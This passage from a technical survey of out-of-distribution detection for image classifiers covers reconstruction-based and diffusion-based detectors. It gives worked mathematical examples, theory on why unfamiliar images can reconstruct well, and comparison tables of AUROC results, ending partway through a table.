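For example, suppose an ID vector of length 5 has an error of 1, and an OOD vector of length 0.5 has an error of 0.4. The plain error is higher for the ID vector. Dividing each error by the vector's length gives 0.2 for the ID vector and 0.8 for the OOD vector, which is the correct order. In the experiment with LSUN crops, this change alone raised the AUROC from 7.5 to 98.1.

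Zhou's full method also splits the reconstruction into two smaller tasks. Its encoder, like the last layer of a classifier, first turns v into one score per class and then turns these scores into probabilities. One decoder recovers v from the class scores, and another recovers the class scores from the probabilities, so each only has to make up for the information lost in one step. The detector converts both reconstruction errors and the largest class probability into values between 0 and 1 that express how typical they are of ID data. It then multiplies the three values, so an input must look typical in all three respects to pass.

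The table shows the main steps, with CIFAR-100 as ID and crops of ImageNet photographs as OOD. The false positive rate is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images.

| Version | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image autoencoder | 89.2 | 42.0% |
| Features, plain error | 36.7 | 99.5% |
| Features, error divided by length | 98.6 | 5.9% |
| Encoder trained as a classifier | 99.1 | 3.0% |
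| Two decoders, three values multiplied | 91.3 | 0.2% |
| The same, with very small values prevented | 99.4 | 1.5% |

The 0.2% rate in the paper's abstract comes from a version with a much lower AUROC than the final one. Multiplying three small values pushes many scores towards zero, including those of some ID images. The version in the last row assumes a wider spread of normal values, so ID data rarely produce such small factors.

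The method works best when the classifier is extremely confident about ID images, so Zhou trained the classifiers without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small. This lowered one classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point and another's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72%. The detector doesn't change a trained classifier, but a developer may have to accept a less accurate one to get the best detection. Unlike a pixel reconstructor, the encoder also requires the class labels of the training data.

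Artificial noise in the resized LSUN and ImageNet test sets may also make their images easier to detect as out-of-distribution. Choi and colleagues removed this noise, but Zhou used the sets as an earlier benchmark had released them, so his AUROCs of 98.4 and 98.5 on them may partly reflect it.

### Diffusion on features

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied a diffusion model to features. They took an image network already trained on ImageNet and left it unchanged. For each input, the detector does the following:

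1. It takes the feature maps from five stages of the network. The early stages describe edges and textures, and the later ones describe parts of objects.
2. It averages each map over the whole image, rescales the averages from each stage, and joins them into one vector z₀ of 720 numbers.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to z₀ with the same formula that pixel-level models use for images.
4. A small diffusion network removes the noise and returns a vector z̃₀.
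5. It compares the two vectors stage by stage. The score is

S = −(1/5) Σ_m cos(f_m, f̃_m),

where f_m and f̃_m are the original and restored features of stage m. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a higher score means a worse restoration.

The cosine ignores vector length, so it avoids the problem Zhou encountered. With CIFAR-100 as ID, using it instead of squared error raised the average AUROC over six OOD datasets from 86.4 to 97.2.

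Yang and colleagues compared their method with DDPM-OOD, which works on pixels, and with an autoencoder that reconstructed the same 720 features. They used CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and seven other datasets as OOD. The table gives AUROC out of 100 for some of the OOD datasets and the average over all seven.

| OOD dataset | DDPM-OOD, pixels | Autoencoder, features | Diffusion, features |
|---|---|---|---|
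| SVHN | 97.3 | 57.7 | 98.9 |
| LSUN | 68.2 | 81.5 | 99.8 |
| MNIST | 83.2 | 95.8 | 99.9 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 35.9 | 81.5 | 99.9 |
| Average of seven | 78.2 | 81.2 | 99.7 |

The diffusion model on features was also about 90 times as fast as DDPM-OOD, processing 999 images per second instead of 11. Its small network handles 720 numbers at a time, and the detector restores them from one noise level instead of a hundred. Detection was best at weak noise levels, between about 3 and 10 out of 100.

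Part of this lead comes from the image network, which was trained on a very large collection of photographs. The diffusion model in DDPM-OOD was trained only on CIFAR-10 and used outside data only through LPIPS. But the autoencoder used the same features and averaged only 81.2, so the features do not explain the whole result. However, Yang and colleagues tested only one such autoencoder, and *MaRS* suggests that how a detector scores an autoencoder's errors can matter a great deal.

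The choice of datasets may also have contributed to the near-perfect average, since house numbers, handwriting and clothing differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in style as well as content. The main comparisons do not include CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the pair on which LMD scored about 60 and Projection Regret 77.5, so they do not show how much features help with near-OOD images. Averaging over the whole image also prevents the detector from showing which part is unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues caution that performance depends on the quality of the image network's features.

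### Weighting each error by its normal variance

*MaRS* (June 2026) goes back to a small autoencoder and changes only how the detector adds up the errors. A large vision network, left unchanged, turns the image into a feature vector z of 384 numbers. An autoencoder with a code of 128 numbers reconstructs it as ẑ, and the difference r = z − ẑ is called the residual. The usual score is the squared length of r, which treats every direction alike. MaRS instead measures the covariance matrix Σ of the residuals on ID data and computes

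S(x) = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r.

Denouden and colleagues applied the same kind of distance to the autoencoder's latent code, whereas MaRS applies it to the reconstruction error. If the residuals are uncorrelated, the MaRS score is the sum of their squares, each divided by that residual's variance on normal data.

An example with two features and invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the autoencoder is usually inaccurate on the first feature, where ID residuals have a variance of 4, and very accurate on the second, where the variance is 0.04. The two are uncorrelated.

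| Input | Residual | Plain squared error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0.1) | 9 + 0.01 = 9.01 | 9/4 + 0.01/0.04 = 2.5 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 0.25/4 + 1/0.04 = 25.06 |

A's plain error is about seven times B's, but A's large residual is only 1.5 standard deviations from zero, which is common in ID data. B's residual on the second feature is five standard deviations from zero, so B's weighted error is ten times A's.

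The method helps only if OOD inputs cause errors where the autoencoder is normally accurate. On microscope images of tumour tissue, over 90% of the normal variance lay in fewer than a third of the directions. In the remaining directions, which the plain error gives almost no weight, the ratio of OOD error to ID error was 1.64 times as large as in the first group.

The tests covered three kinds of medical image. In the table below, the linear method fits a flat surface to the ID features and scores each input by the squared distance from its features to that surface.

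| OOD inputs | Autoencoder, plain error | Linear method | MaRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue, other scanners | 86.5 | 92.1 | 93.4 |
| Tumour tissue, near-OOD | 77.8 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Tumour tissue, far-OOD | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Children's chest X-rays, adults as ID | 92.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| Other types of skin lesion | 50.9 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Average | 81.6 | 85.0 | 86.0 |

Weighting the residuals raised the average AUROC by 4.5 points without changing the autoencoder, so the reconstructions contained information that the plain error did not use. The linear method achieves most of this gain without an autoencoder, so combining a non-linear network with weighted errors adds about one point. A detector that measures distances between features without reconstructing anything averaged 85.3 and was slightly better than MaRS on near-OOD tissue, at 83.8, but it needs class labels.

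The extra computation should be small, since the autoencoder has only a few layers and the weighting is one multiplication by a 384×384 matrix. But the vision network also has to run, which adds negligible computation only if the deployed model already computes those features. Estimating the covariance matrix also requires enough ID data. If the developer underestimates a variance of 0.04 as 0.01, a normal residual of 0.2 counts four times as much as it should. The skin-lesion model had only 1,535 training images, and MaRS scored 59.2 on it, the best of the nine detectors compared but still close to guessing.

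## Why unfamiliar inputs can be reconstructed well

Reconstruction error measures how hard an input is to restore, and some inputs are easy for almost any network to restore. An image of a house number on a plain door consists mostly of smooth areas, which a network can restore by averaging the noise away, even if it was trained without any house numbers. A photograph of a dog in long grass has fine detail that noise destroys, so even a network trained on such photographs restores it with a sizeable error.

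Javid and colleagues measured how well a diffusion model detects OOD inputs from squared error alone. They used one-step restorations from five weak noise levels. The table gives the AUROC out of 100, with one row for each ID dataset.

| ID \ OOD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 60.1 | 82.7 | 14.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.4 | – | 69.7 | 12.2 |
| CelebA | 99.6 | 99.3 | – | 55.8 |
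| SVHN | 99.3 | 99.4 | 100.0 | – |

The plain autoencoder's reversal recurs here, but only when the model has trained on varied photographs and the OOD images are house numbers.

### Why simple images have low errors

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, give a formula that relates simplicity to error. Any image is a sum of basic patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient c. After noise of standard deviation s, a good denoiser keeps the patterns whose coefficients are larger than the noise and drops the others. Each pattern it keeps lets in noise worth s², and each one it drops costs c². If it keeps K patterns, the total error is about

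K s² + Σ c² (summed over the dropped patterns).

Suppose s = 0.1. A smooth image might need 20 patterns, and dropping the rest might add 0.05 to the error, for a total of 0.25. A detailed image might need 300, with 1.0 added by the dropped patterns, for a total of 4.0. Training affects which patterns the network uses, but once they are fixed, the formula doesn't depend on whether the image is familiar.

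*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, most of all at low noise levels. Other generative models share this weakness.

### Splitting the difference in error

Javid and colleagues derive an exact expression for the difference between the average OOD and ID errors. It is simplest to write when the noise is added without shrinking the image, so that the noisy input is y = x + sε. Let p be the distribution of ID images and q the distribution of OOD images. The best possible denoiser for ID data, in squared error, returns the average of all the ID images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability:

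D_p(y) = E_p[x | y].

D_q is the best denoiser for OOD data, defined in the same way. The detector never has D_q, but it is useful for the analysis. The difference in error is

Δ = E_q‖x − D_p(y)‖² − E_p‖x − D_p(y)‖².

A detector needs Δ to be positive. To split it, write the error on an OOD image as the sum of two parts:

x − D_p(y) = (x − D_q(y)) + (D_q(y) − D_p(y)).

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because D_q(y) is by definition the average of x given y. Subtracting the ID error leaves Δ = B + M, where

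B = E_q‖x − D_q(y)‖² − E_p‖x − D_p(y)‖²,

M = E_q‖D_q(y) − D_p(y)‖².

B, the difference in denoising difficulty, is the error on OOD images restored by their own best denoiser minus the error on ID images restored by theirs. It is negative when the OOD images are easier. M, the mismatch, is the extra error from using the ID denoiser on OOD images. It is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The OOD images therefore have the lower average error exactly when −B is larger than M, which means they are easier to denoise by more than the wrong denoiser adds in error.

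An example with one number per input illustrates both terms. ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, OOD values follow one with mean 0 and variance 1, and the added noise has s = 1. The best ID denoiser multiplies y by 4/5 and has an average error of 0.80 on ID values. The best OOD denoiser multiplies y by 1/2 and has an average error of 0.50 on OOD values, so B = −0.30. The two denoisers differ by 0.3y, and y² averages 2 on OOD data, so M = 0.09 × 2 = 0.18. The sum is −0.12, which matches the difference between the ID denoiser's average error on OOD values (0.68) and on ID values (0.80). Javid and colleagues show that the ID denoiser has a lower average error on OOD data than on ID data at every noise level in cases like this one, where both distributions are normal with the same mean and the OOD data vary less.

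They also estimated B and M for real images, using the two reversed pairs from the table. This required a second diffusion model, trained on house numbers, to stand in for D_q. B was negative, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of it. The sum of the two estimates was within 8.3% of the observed difference, so the formula describes these trained networks fairly well.

### When the denoiser averages two possibilities

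OOD data can also be easy to restore because they lie between groups of ID data. Suppose every ID input is either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and the OOD input is 0. The best ID denoiser is

D_p(y) = tanh(y/s²),

which moves smoothly from −1 to +1 as y increases. With s = 3, a noisy value of y = 1 could easily have come from either ID value, so the denoiser returns 0.11, close to the midpoint. If the original was +1, the squared error is 0.79. If it was the OOD value 0, the squared error is only 0.01. With s = 0.3, the denoiser commits itself. An OOD input that noise has moved to y = 0.3 becomes 0.997, with a squared error of about 0.99.

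The table gives the expected squared errors over all noise draws.

| Noise s | ID error | OOD error | Difference Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.77 | +0.77 |

The order changes near s = 0.95. The OOD input in this example is always 0, so the best denoiser for it makes no error. Therefore, B is minus the ID error and M is the OOD error.

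These figures are for one-step restoration, but removing the noise gradually does not solve the problem. An ideal diffusion model that adds fresh noise at each step would end at −1 or +1, so the OOD input would always have a squared error of 1. At s = 3, an ID input would often end at the wrong value, and its average squared error would be about 1.8.

The two-sheet theorem from Javid and colleagues extends the example to any number of dimensions. The ID data are split equally between two parallel flat sheets a distance ω apart. The OOD data lie on the plane midway between them, and all three groups follow the same normal distribution along their sheets. The average reconstruction error is lower for OOD data when ω/s is small enough, and lower for ID data when it is large enough. Errors along the sheets cancel, so only the direction between the sheets matters, and the calculation is the same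 as in the example. Since ω was 2 in the example, the order of the two errors reverses when s is a little under half the distance between the sheets.

With complete noise, the best denoiser returns the average ID image every time. The error is then the squared distance from that average, and Javid and colleagues give the limit as

Δ → V_q − V_p + ‖μ_q − μ_p‖²,

where V is the total variance of each distribution and μ its mean. A set of low-contrast images close to the average ID image would therefore look more familiar than the ID images themselves.

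### Why trained denoisers restore more than they have seen

So far the denoiser has been ideal, so no amount of training would remove these reversals. A trained reconstructor R makes additional errors. The step that removed the cross term works for any function of y, so the difference becomes

Δ = B + E_q‖D_q(y) − R(y)‖² − E_p‖D_p(y) − R(y)‖².

The last term is the network's avoidable error on ID data. Better training can reduce it, which helps detection. B depends only on the two sources of data and the noise, so training can't change it. The middle term makes OOD inputs stand out, and it shrinks if the network can restore images it was never trained on.

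Good denoisers have to generalise to some extent, as Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, make clear. They consider a denoiser that is ideal for its finite training set, which returns a weighted average of the training images xᵢ, with weights proportional to

exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2s²).

At low noise, nearly all the weight goes to one training image. For example, if s = 0.3 and the squared distances from y to two training images are 10 and 12, the closer one gets about 67,000 times the weight of the other. Such a denoiser would replace a house number with a training photograph, producing the large error that a detector needs. But it would also replace a new photograph from the ID source, and that error would be large too.

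Real networks stop memorising when trained on enough data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on between one and 100,000 photographs of faces. With 100,000, a denoiser's error was essentially the same on training images and new faces at every noise level. Two networks trained on separate sets of that size also turned the same noise into nearly identical new faces, so what they learned hardly depended on which photographs they were trained on.

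The networks also tended to use patterns that ripple along the edges in an image and across its smooth areas. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested this tendency with images of discs that varied only in position, size and brightness. At weak noise, an ideal denoiser needs five patterns for these images, one for each way they can vary. The trained network used those five but also kept extra ripples along the edge and in the background, so it removed less noise than an ideal denoiser would. The network also did substantially worse on faces when the researchers rearranged the pixels of every face in the same scrambled order, which destroys edges and smooth areas.

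A network with this preference may restore a house number well because the patterns adapt to the edges in each input. This is an inference, since Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested their denoisers on new images similar to their training images.

Kamb and Ganguli trace generalisation to two properties of convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends on a limited neighbourhood of the input, and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears. They derived the best denoiser with these properties, allowing for the effect of image borders, and found that it builds images by combining patches from the training images. Given the same starting noise, this denoiser and trained convolutional networks produced closely matching images, with a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-matching network on each of four datasets.

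Their simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white. A denoiser limited to 3×3 patches can generate any image in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch, such as one with a black left half and a white right half. At low noise, it would return that image almost unchanged, although the image is unlike either training image. An ideal denoiser without this limit would return one of the training images or a blend of them. In the trained networks, the neighbourhood used to denoise each pixel shrank to less than about five pixels across towards the end of noise removal. At low noise, an unfamiliar image may therefore be restored well if its small patches are familiar.

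This explanation is less complete for networks with attention layers, which combine information from the whole image. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the patch theory reached a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a denoiser that memorises. The U-Net in DDPM-OOD also has attention. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports the finding about ripples in convolutional diffusion models but reports that a transformer does not appear to produce them. Transformers may generalise to unfamiliar images in some other way.

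### Which remedies address the cause

Using several noise levels helps when the order depends on the amount of noise. In the two-sheet case, weak noise gives the right order, so including weak levels gives a detector a useful signal, although strong levels partly cancel it in a signed average. Averaging cannot help when the OOD data are simpler at every level, which probably explains why squared error failed on house numbers with five noise levels in the table above and with a hundred in DDPM-OOD. A narrower range of levels doesn't remove both problems either, because strong noise makes the denoiser average separate groups of ID data, and complexity influences diffusion likelihoods most at weak noise.

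Perceptual distances such as LPIPS change which images are easy to reconstruct. The split into B and M also applies to squared differences between features, with the features of x replacing x. B then depends on how well the noisy input determines those features for OOD images compared with ID images. House numbers are easy to restore in pixels but evidently harder in LPIPS features, which would explain why LPIPS corrected the order for models trained on CIFAR-10. This result may not hold for other datasets. With ImageNet photographs at 64×64 pixels as ID and house numbers as OOD, Javid and colleagues report an AUROC of only 20.8 for DDPM-OOD, even though it uses LPIPS. LMD, which uses LPIPS with masks, scored 90.1, so the type of corruption may have mattered a great deal for this pair.

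A two-sided threshold flags inputs whose error is unusually low as well as those whose error is unusually high. Graham and colleagues included a two-sided test in their comparison, but it used Glow's likelihood instead of reconstruction error. It scores an input by how far its log-likelihood is above or below the training average. The table gives AUROC out of 100.

| ID, OOD | Low likelihood only | Distance from average |
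|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 6.1 | 88.6 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 5.9 | 88.8 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 8.5 | 81.1 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 99.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 52.3 | 40.3 |
| CelebA, top to bottom | 57.9 | 51.2 |

The two-sided test corrected the three reversed pairs and only slightly worsened results on the pair that already worked. It did worse on faces under a model trained on CIFAR-10, because the faces tended to be closer to the average than the CIFAR-10 photographs were. A two-sided threshold on reconstruction error should have the same weakness. In the example with −1 and +1, the expected ID and OOD errors are equal near s = 0.95, so a threshold on the expected error cannot separate them in either direction. A two-sided threshold would also flag some unusually simple ID images, such as a photograph of a clear sky.

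Mirrored and upside-down images are a useful test of the theory. Flipping an image does not change how hard it is to denoise, because any noise pattern is as likely as its flipped version. B is therefore exactly zero, and with an ideal denoiser the average error on flipped images can't be lower than on the originals. Consistent with this, the single-level detector tested by Graham and colleagues had AUROCs from 49.4 to 81.0 on eight sets of flipped images, none clearly below 50. With B at zero, however, detection depends entirely on the mismatch, which is small if the network restores flipped images about as well as the originals. In that case, more noise levels help little, and a two-sided threshold doesn't help because the errors are neither unusually high nor unusually low.

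With each remedy, the detector still relies only on the size of the reconstruction error. Javid and colleagues therefore also measure how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input.

### Does this apply to masked autoencoders?

The split into B and M also holds for masked autoencoders, which hide patches instead of adding Gaussian noise. Let v be the visible patches and h the hidden ones. The best prediction of h in squared error is its average given v, and the cross term disappears for the same reason as before. B now compares how well the visible patches determine the hidden ones in OOD and ID images.

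A masked autoencoder can also reconstruct OOD images better than ID images. Suppose the hidden part of an ID image is equally likely to be −1 or +1, whatever the visible part shows, and the hidden part of an OOD image is always 0. The best prediction for ID images is 0, which gives an average error of 1 on ID images and no error on OOD images. Real OOD images may have the same advantage if they contain large areas of even colour.

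However, a few unmasked patches may be enough to identify which of several familiar patterns the image follows, and the model then no longer has to predict an average. How often that happens depends on the mask ratio and the data. The two-sheet theorem assumes Gaussian noise, so it can't be used to calculate the mask ratio at which the order would change.

The size of the mismatch is also uncertain, because the explanations of generalisation above come mostly from convolutional denoisers, while masked autoencoders are transformers. The formula also does not cover detectors that use the largest error in the image, as MAEDAY does, because it describes average squared error. A direct test would be to train a masked autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and compare its errors on hidden patches of new photographs and of house numbers at several mask ratios. None of the masked-autoencoder studies above did this.

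## Other signals from the same diffusion model

A trained denoiser produces a restored image that can be compared with the original. At each noise level, it also gives a direction in which to move the noisy input. A detector can measure how this direction changes along a path, or how the output changes when the input is altered slightly. Several detectors from 2024 to 2026 use such measurements because reconstruction error can be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. They all use an already trained diffusion model without changing its weights.

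### The shape of the path to noise

DiffPath, which Heng, Thiery and Soh presented at NeurIPS 2024, relies on the same probability-flow equation as ODEED, the satellite-image detector, but it follows the path in one direction only and measures its shape. At step k the network predicts a noise image e_k, which sets the direction of the path at that point. In simplified form, the detector records two sums:

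L = Σ_k ‖e_k‖ and C = Σ_k ‖e_{k+1} − e_k‖.

L measures how fast the image moves, and C measures how much its velocity changes. Suppose that, for a two-pixel image, one path has the directions (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0), and another has (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Every direction has length 1, so L is 3 for both paths, but C is 0 for the straight path and about 1.53 for the bent one. The detector fits a density to such summaries on ID data and flags inputs whose values are rare.

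The ID data are used only to fit that density, so one diffusion model can serve many tasks. The published tests often use a model trained on celebrity faces to separate, for example, house numbers from small photographs. This would suit a developer who has too few ID images to train a diffusion model. However, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, object that DiffPath's settings came from a search on the OOD benchmarks themselves. Abdi and colleagues (2025) adapted the approach to medical images with a path of only five steps. Another of their 2025 detectors appears in later comparisons as DiffPathV2.

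### How strongly the output reacts to the input

The Jacobian J of a denoiser D is the matrix of its partial derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j,

J_ij = ∂D_i / ∂y_j,

is the rate at which output pixel i changes when input pixel j changes. For a 32×32 colour image, J has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, about 9.4 million entries. Detectors avoid computing them all by probing one direction v at a time:

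Jv ≈ (D(y + δv) − D(y − δv)) / 2δ,

where δ is a small number.

The Jacobian is useful because it reveals how uncertain the denoiser should be. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy input y, and their spread is the posterior covariance. If noise of standard deviation s was added without shrinking the image, the best denoiser for ID data satisfies an identity that Javid and colleagues credit to Miyasawa:

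Cov[x | y] = s² J(y).

A slight change in y hardly moves the output when only one clean image is plausible, but moves it a lot when y could have come from either of two, because the change alters their relative probabilities.

In the case with ID values of −1 and +1 and an OOD value of 0, the best denoiser is tanh(y/s²), so the identity gives a posterior variance of 1 − tanh²(y/s²). The table compares the average posterior variance with the average reconstruction error to show what the variance adds.

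| Noise s | ID error | OOD error | ID variance | OOD variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.001 | 0.23 |

The error is lower for the OOD value than for the in-distribution value at the two higher noise levels, which is the wrong order, whereas the variance orders them correctly at all three. Javid and colleagues prove that the total variance gives the correct order for their two parallel sheets at every noise level between none and complete. Its advantage falls to zero as the noise becomes complete and is already tiny at s = 3.

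Posterior variance does not correct every case in which reconstruction error ranks ID and OOD inputs in the wrong order. In the earlier example with two normal distributions and noise of s = 1, the error ranked the two groups wrongly, and the variance cannot distinguish them. The best ID denoiser multiplies every input by 4/5, so its Jacobian is 4/5 everywhere and the posterior variance is 0.80 for both ID and OOD inputs.

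EigenScore, which Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, uses the largest eigenvalues of the posterior covariance, which measure the uncertainty in the directions where it is greatest. It finds them iteratively. The usual method, power iteration, starts with a random direction, multiplies it by J using the probe above, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. If J scales two perpendicular directions by 0.9 and 0.3, each round triples the share of the first relative to the second. After three rounds, an equal mixture has become 27 to 1, and J scales the result by close to 0.9, the largest eigenvalue.

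### Comparing slope with curvature

SCOPED combines the Jacobian with the slope of the log-density. Write p_s for the distribution of noisy ID images. A denoiser provides the gradient of log p_s, which points towards more probable images:

g(y) = (D(y) − y) / s².

The Jacobian provides the total curvature κ(y), which for an image with d colour values is

κ(y) = (d − tr J(y)) / s²,

where the trace tr J is the sum of the diagonal entries of J. The statistic is the ratio

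T(y) = ‖g(y)‖² / κ(y).

Averaged over data from the distribution, ‖g‖² and κ are equal, so Barkley and colleagues expect T to be close to 1 for typical inputs. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ² in every direction, T = ‖y‖²/(dσ²). When d = 3,072, T has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.026 over samples from this distribution. An input twice as far from the mean as usual gives T = 4. At the mean itself, T = 0, although the probability density is highest there. A likelihood threshold would accept that point, whereas its low T indicates that samples almost never fall there.

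SCOPED estimates the trace of the Jacobian J with Hutchinson's method, which takes little compute. The method draws a random vector v and calculates vᵀJv, whose average over many draws approaches the trace. For example, a 2×2 Jacobian with 0.9 and 0.3 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere has a trace of 1.2. The vector (1, 1) gives 1.6 and (1, −1) gives 0.8, which average to 1.2. Barkley and colleagues report that one draw is often enough.

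On real data T is not reliably 1, so the detector learns its usual values from ID data. It fits a smooth density h to them and scores a new input by −log h(T), which flags both unusually low and unusually high values. For images, it computes this score at an early noise level and at a middle one where about 95% of the signal remains, and keeps the larger score. Barkley and colleagues chose both levels with ID data alone. They also tested T on simulated humanoid robots that learned either to stand or to walk. With a model trained on one task, T stayed near 1 for movements from that task and was higher and more scattered for movements from the other. Harder cases still require a density, and the detector will always miss an OOD input with an ordinary T.

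### Rotating and flipping the input

If an image and its mirror image are equally likely in the ID data, mirroring a noisy input should simply mirror the denoiser's prediction. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, score an input by how far the prediction departs from this rule. For each of a few noise levels, the detector does the following:

1. It adds noise to the image, which gives y, and records the predicted noise e(y).
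2. It transforms y in seven ways: no change, two flips, rotations by 90° and 180°, and shifts by one pixel in each direction, with pixels that leave one side re-entering on the other.
3. It runs the network on each transformed image g·y and undoes the transformation on the prediction.
4. It averages the squared differences from the original prediction, and divides by the size of that prediction:

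R(y) = average over g of ‖g⁻¹·e(g·y) − e(y)‖² / ‖e(y)‖².

A one-dimensional example shows why this can detect something that the size of the prediction does not. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the squared gradient of the log-density averages 1 whatever the mean. But under the transformation from x to −x, the squared difference in step 4, before the division, is four times the square of the mean, so it is 0 for a mean of 0 and 36 for a mean of 3.

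Few image collections are fully symmetric. Faces and house numbers, for example, are seldom upside down, so R will not be zero even for ID images. The detector therefore calibrates R on ID data and uses only the noise levels at which R varies least relative to its average. Rouzoumka and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may perform worse on data without suitable symmetries.

Open sea in radar images is closer to the ideal, because it looks much the same in every orientation. Rouzoumka and colleagues applied a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs to radar patches, without further training. The differences were small over open water and concentrated on ships and their wakes, so the method produced a map of the anomaly as well as a score.

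### Sensitivity inside the network

A denoiser's later layers can weaken or cancel an earlier layer's response to a change in the input, so the output may not show it. DUO therefore measures sensitivity in an intermediate decoder layer and adds it to the reconstruction error. For example, suppose a feature is φ(x) = x for ID inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and φ(x) = 2(x − 2) for OOD inputs spread evenly between 2 and 2.5. Both groups then have feature values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the values cannot separate the groups. But the feature is more sensitive to changes in the OOD inputs, where its squared slope is 4 instead of 1.

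For a real image, the sensitivity score takes four steps:

1. Add weak noise to the image and pick 32 random directions v₁ to v₃₂ of length 1.
2. Move the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards along each direction, and record the change in the features:

   r_j = (φ(y + δv_j) − φ(y − δv_j)) / 2δ.

3. Stack the 32 results as the rows of a matrix R, and add up the three largest eigenvalues of RRᵀ. The sum is large if the features react strongly along a few directions.
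4. Repeat at three noise levels and combine the results, after scaling each by its mean and standard deviation on ID data.

Javid and colleagues have to choose the layer without OOD inputs, so they rotate ID images or turn them upside down and pick the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals. They then keep the three noise levels at which sensitivity varies least among unaltered ID images.

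The final score is γz_R + (1 − γ)z_J, where z_R is the standardized reconstruction error and z_J the standardized sensitivity. The altered images also determine the weight γ. If they raise the error by Δ_R standard deviations and the sensitivity by Δ_J, and ρ is the correlation between the two on ID data, then the weight that best separates the averages is

γ = (Δ_R − ρΔ_J) / ((1 − ρ)(Δ_R + Δ_J)),

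provided that this lies between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, Δ_R was 0.44, Δ_J was 2.63 and ρ was −0.10, which gives γ = 0.21, so the error received about a fifth of the weight. For faces, where rotation raised the error much more, γ was 0.51.

The table shows how the two parts contribute to the AUROC, which is given here on a scale from 0 to 1. The average covers all 12 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN house numbers and CelebA faces.

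| ID, OOD | Error only | Sensitivity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100, CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| Average of 12 pairs | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

Sensitivity corrects the reversal on house numbers, and the error improves detection where the OOD images are more complex than the ID images. With CIFAR-100 as ID and faces as OOD, sensitivity is no better than guessing, and combining it with the error works less well than the error alone. The altered images led to a poor choice of layer and noise levels for this pair. When Javid and colleagues chose them using a separate set of faces instead, the score rose to 0.769, but this test is favourable because those faces came from the same collection as the OOD images.

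Looking inside the network helps most clearly with images of house numbers. In the examples Javid and colleagues examined at one noise level, intermediate features were more sensitive for house numbers than for in-distribution images, while the output was about equally or less sensitive.

### Twelve pairs, eight detectors

Javid and colleagues compared DUO with the other detectors on the same 12 pairs. The reconstruction detectors were DDPM-OOD, which uses many noise levels, and LMD, which repaints masked regions. The table gives the AUROC.

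| ID, OOD | DUO | EigenScore | DDPM-OOD | DiffPathV2 | GEPC | DiffPath | LMD | SCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.995 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.848 | 0.881 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 1.000 | 0.888 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.964 | 0.950 | 0.877 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.876 | 0.880 | 0.618 | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.554 | 0.601 | 0.553 |
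| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.986 | 0.810 | 0.944 | 0.812 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.821 | 0.658 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.642 | 0.862 | 0.935 | 0.885 | 0.834 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.657 | 0.642 | 0.462 | 0.483 | 0.427 | 0.475 | 0.569 | 0.446 |
| CIFAR-100, CelebA | 0.544 | 0.427 | 0.496 | 0.513 | 0.563 | 0.887 | 0.595 | 0.821 |
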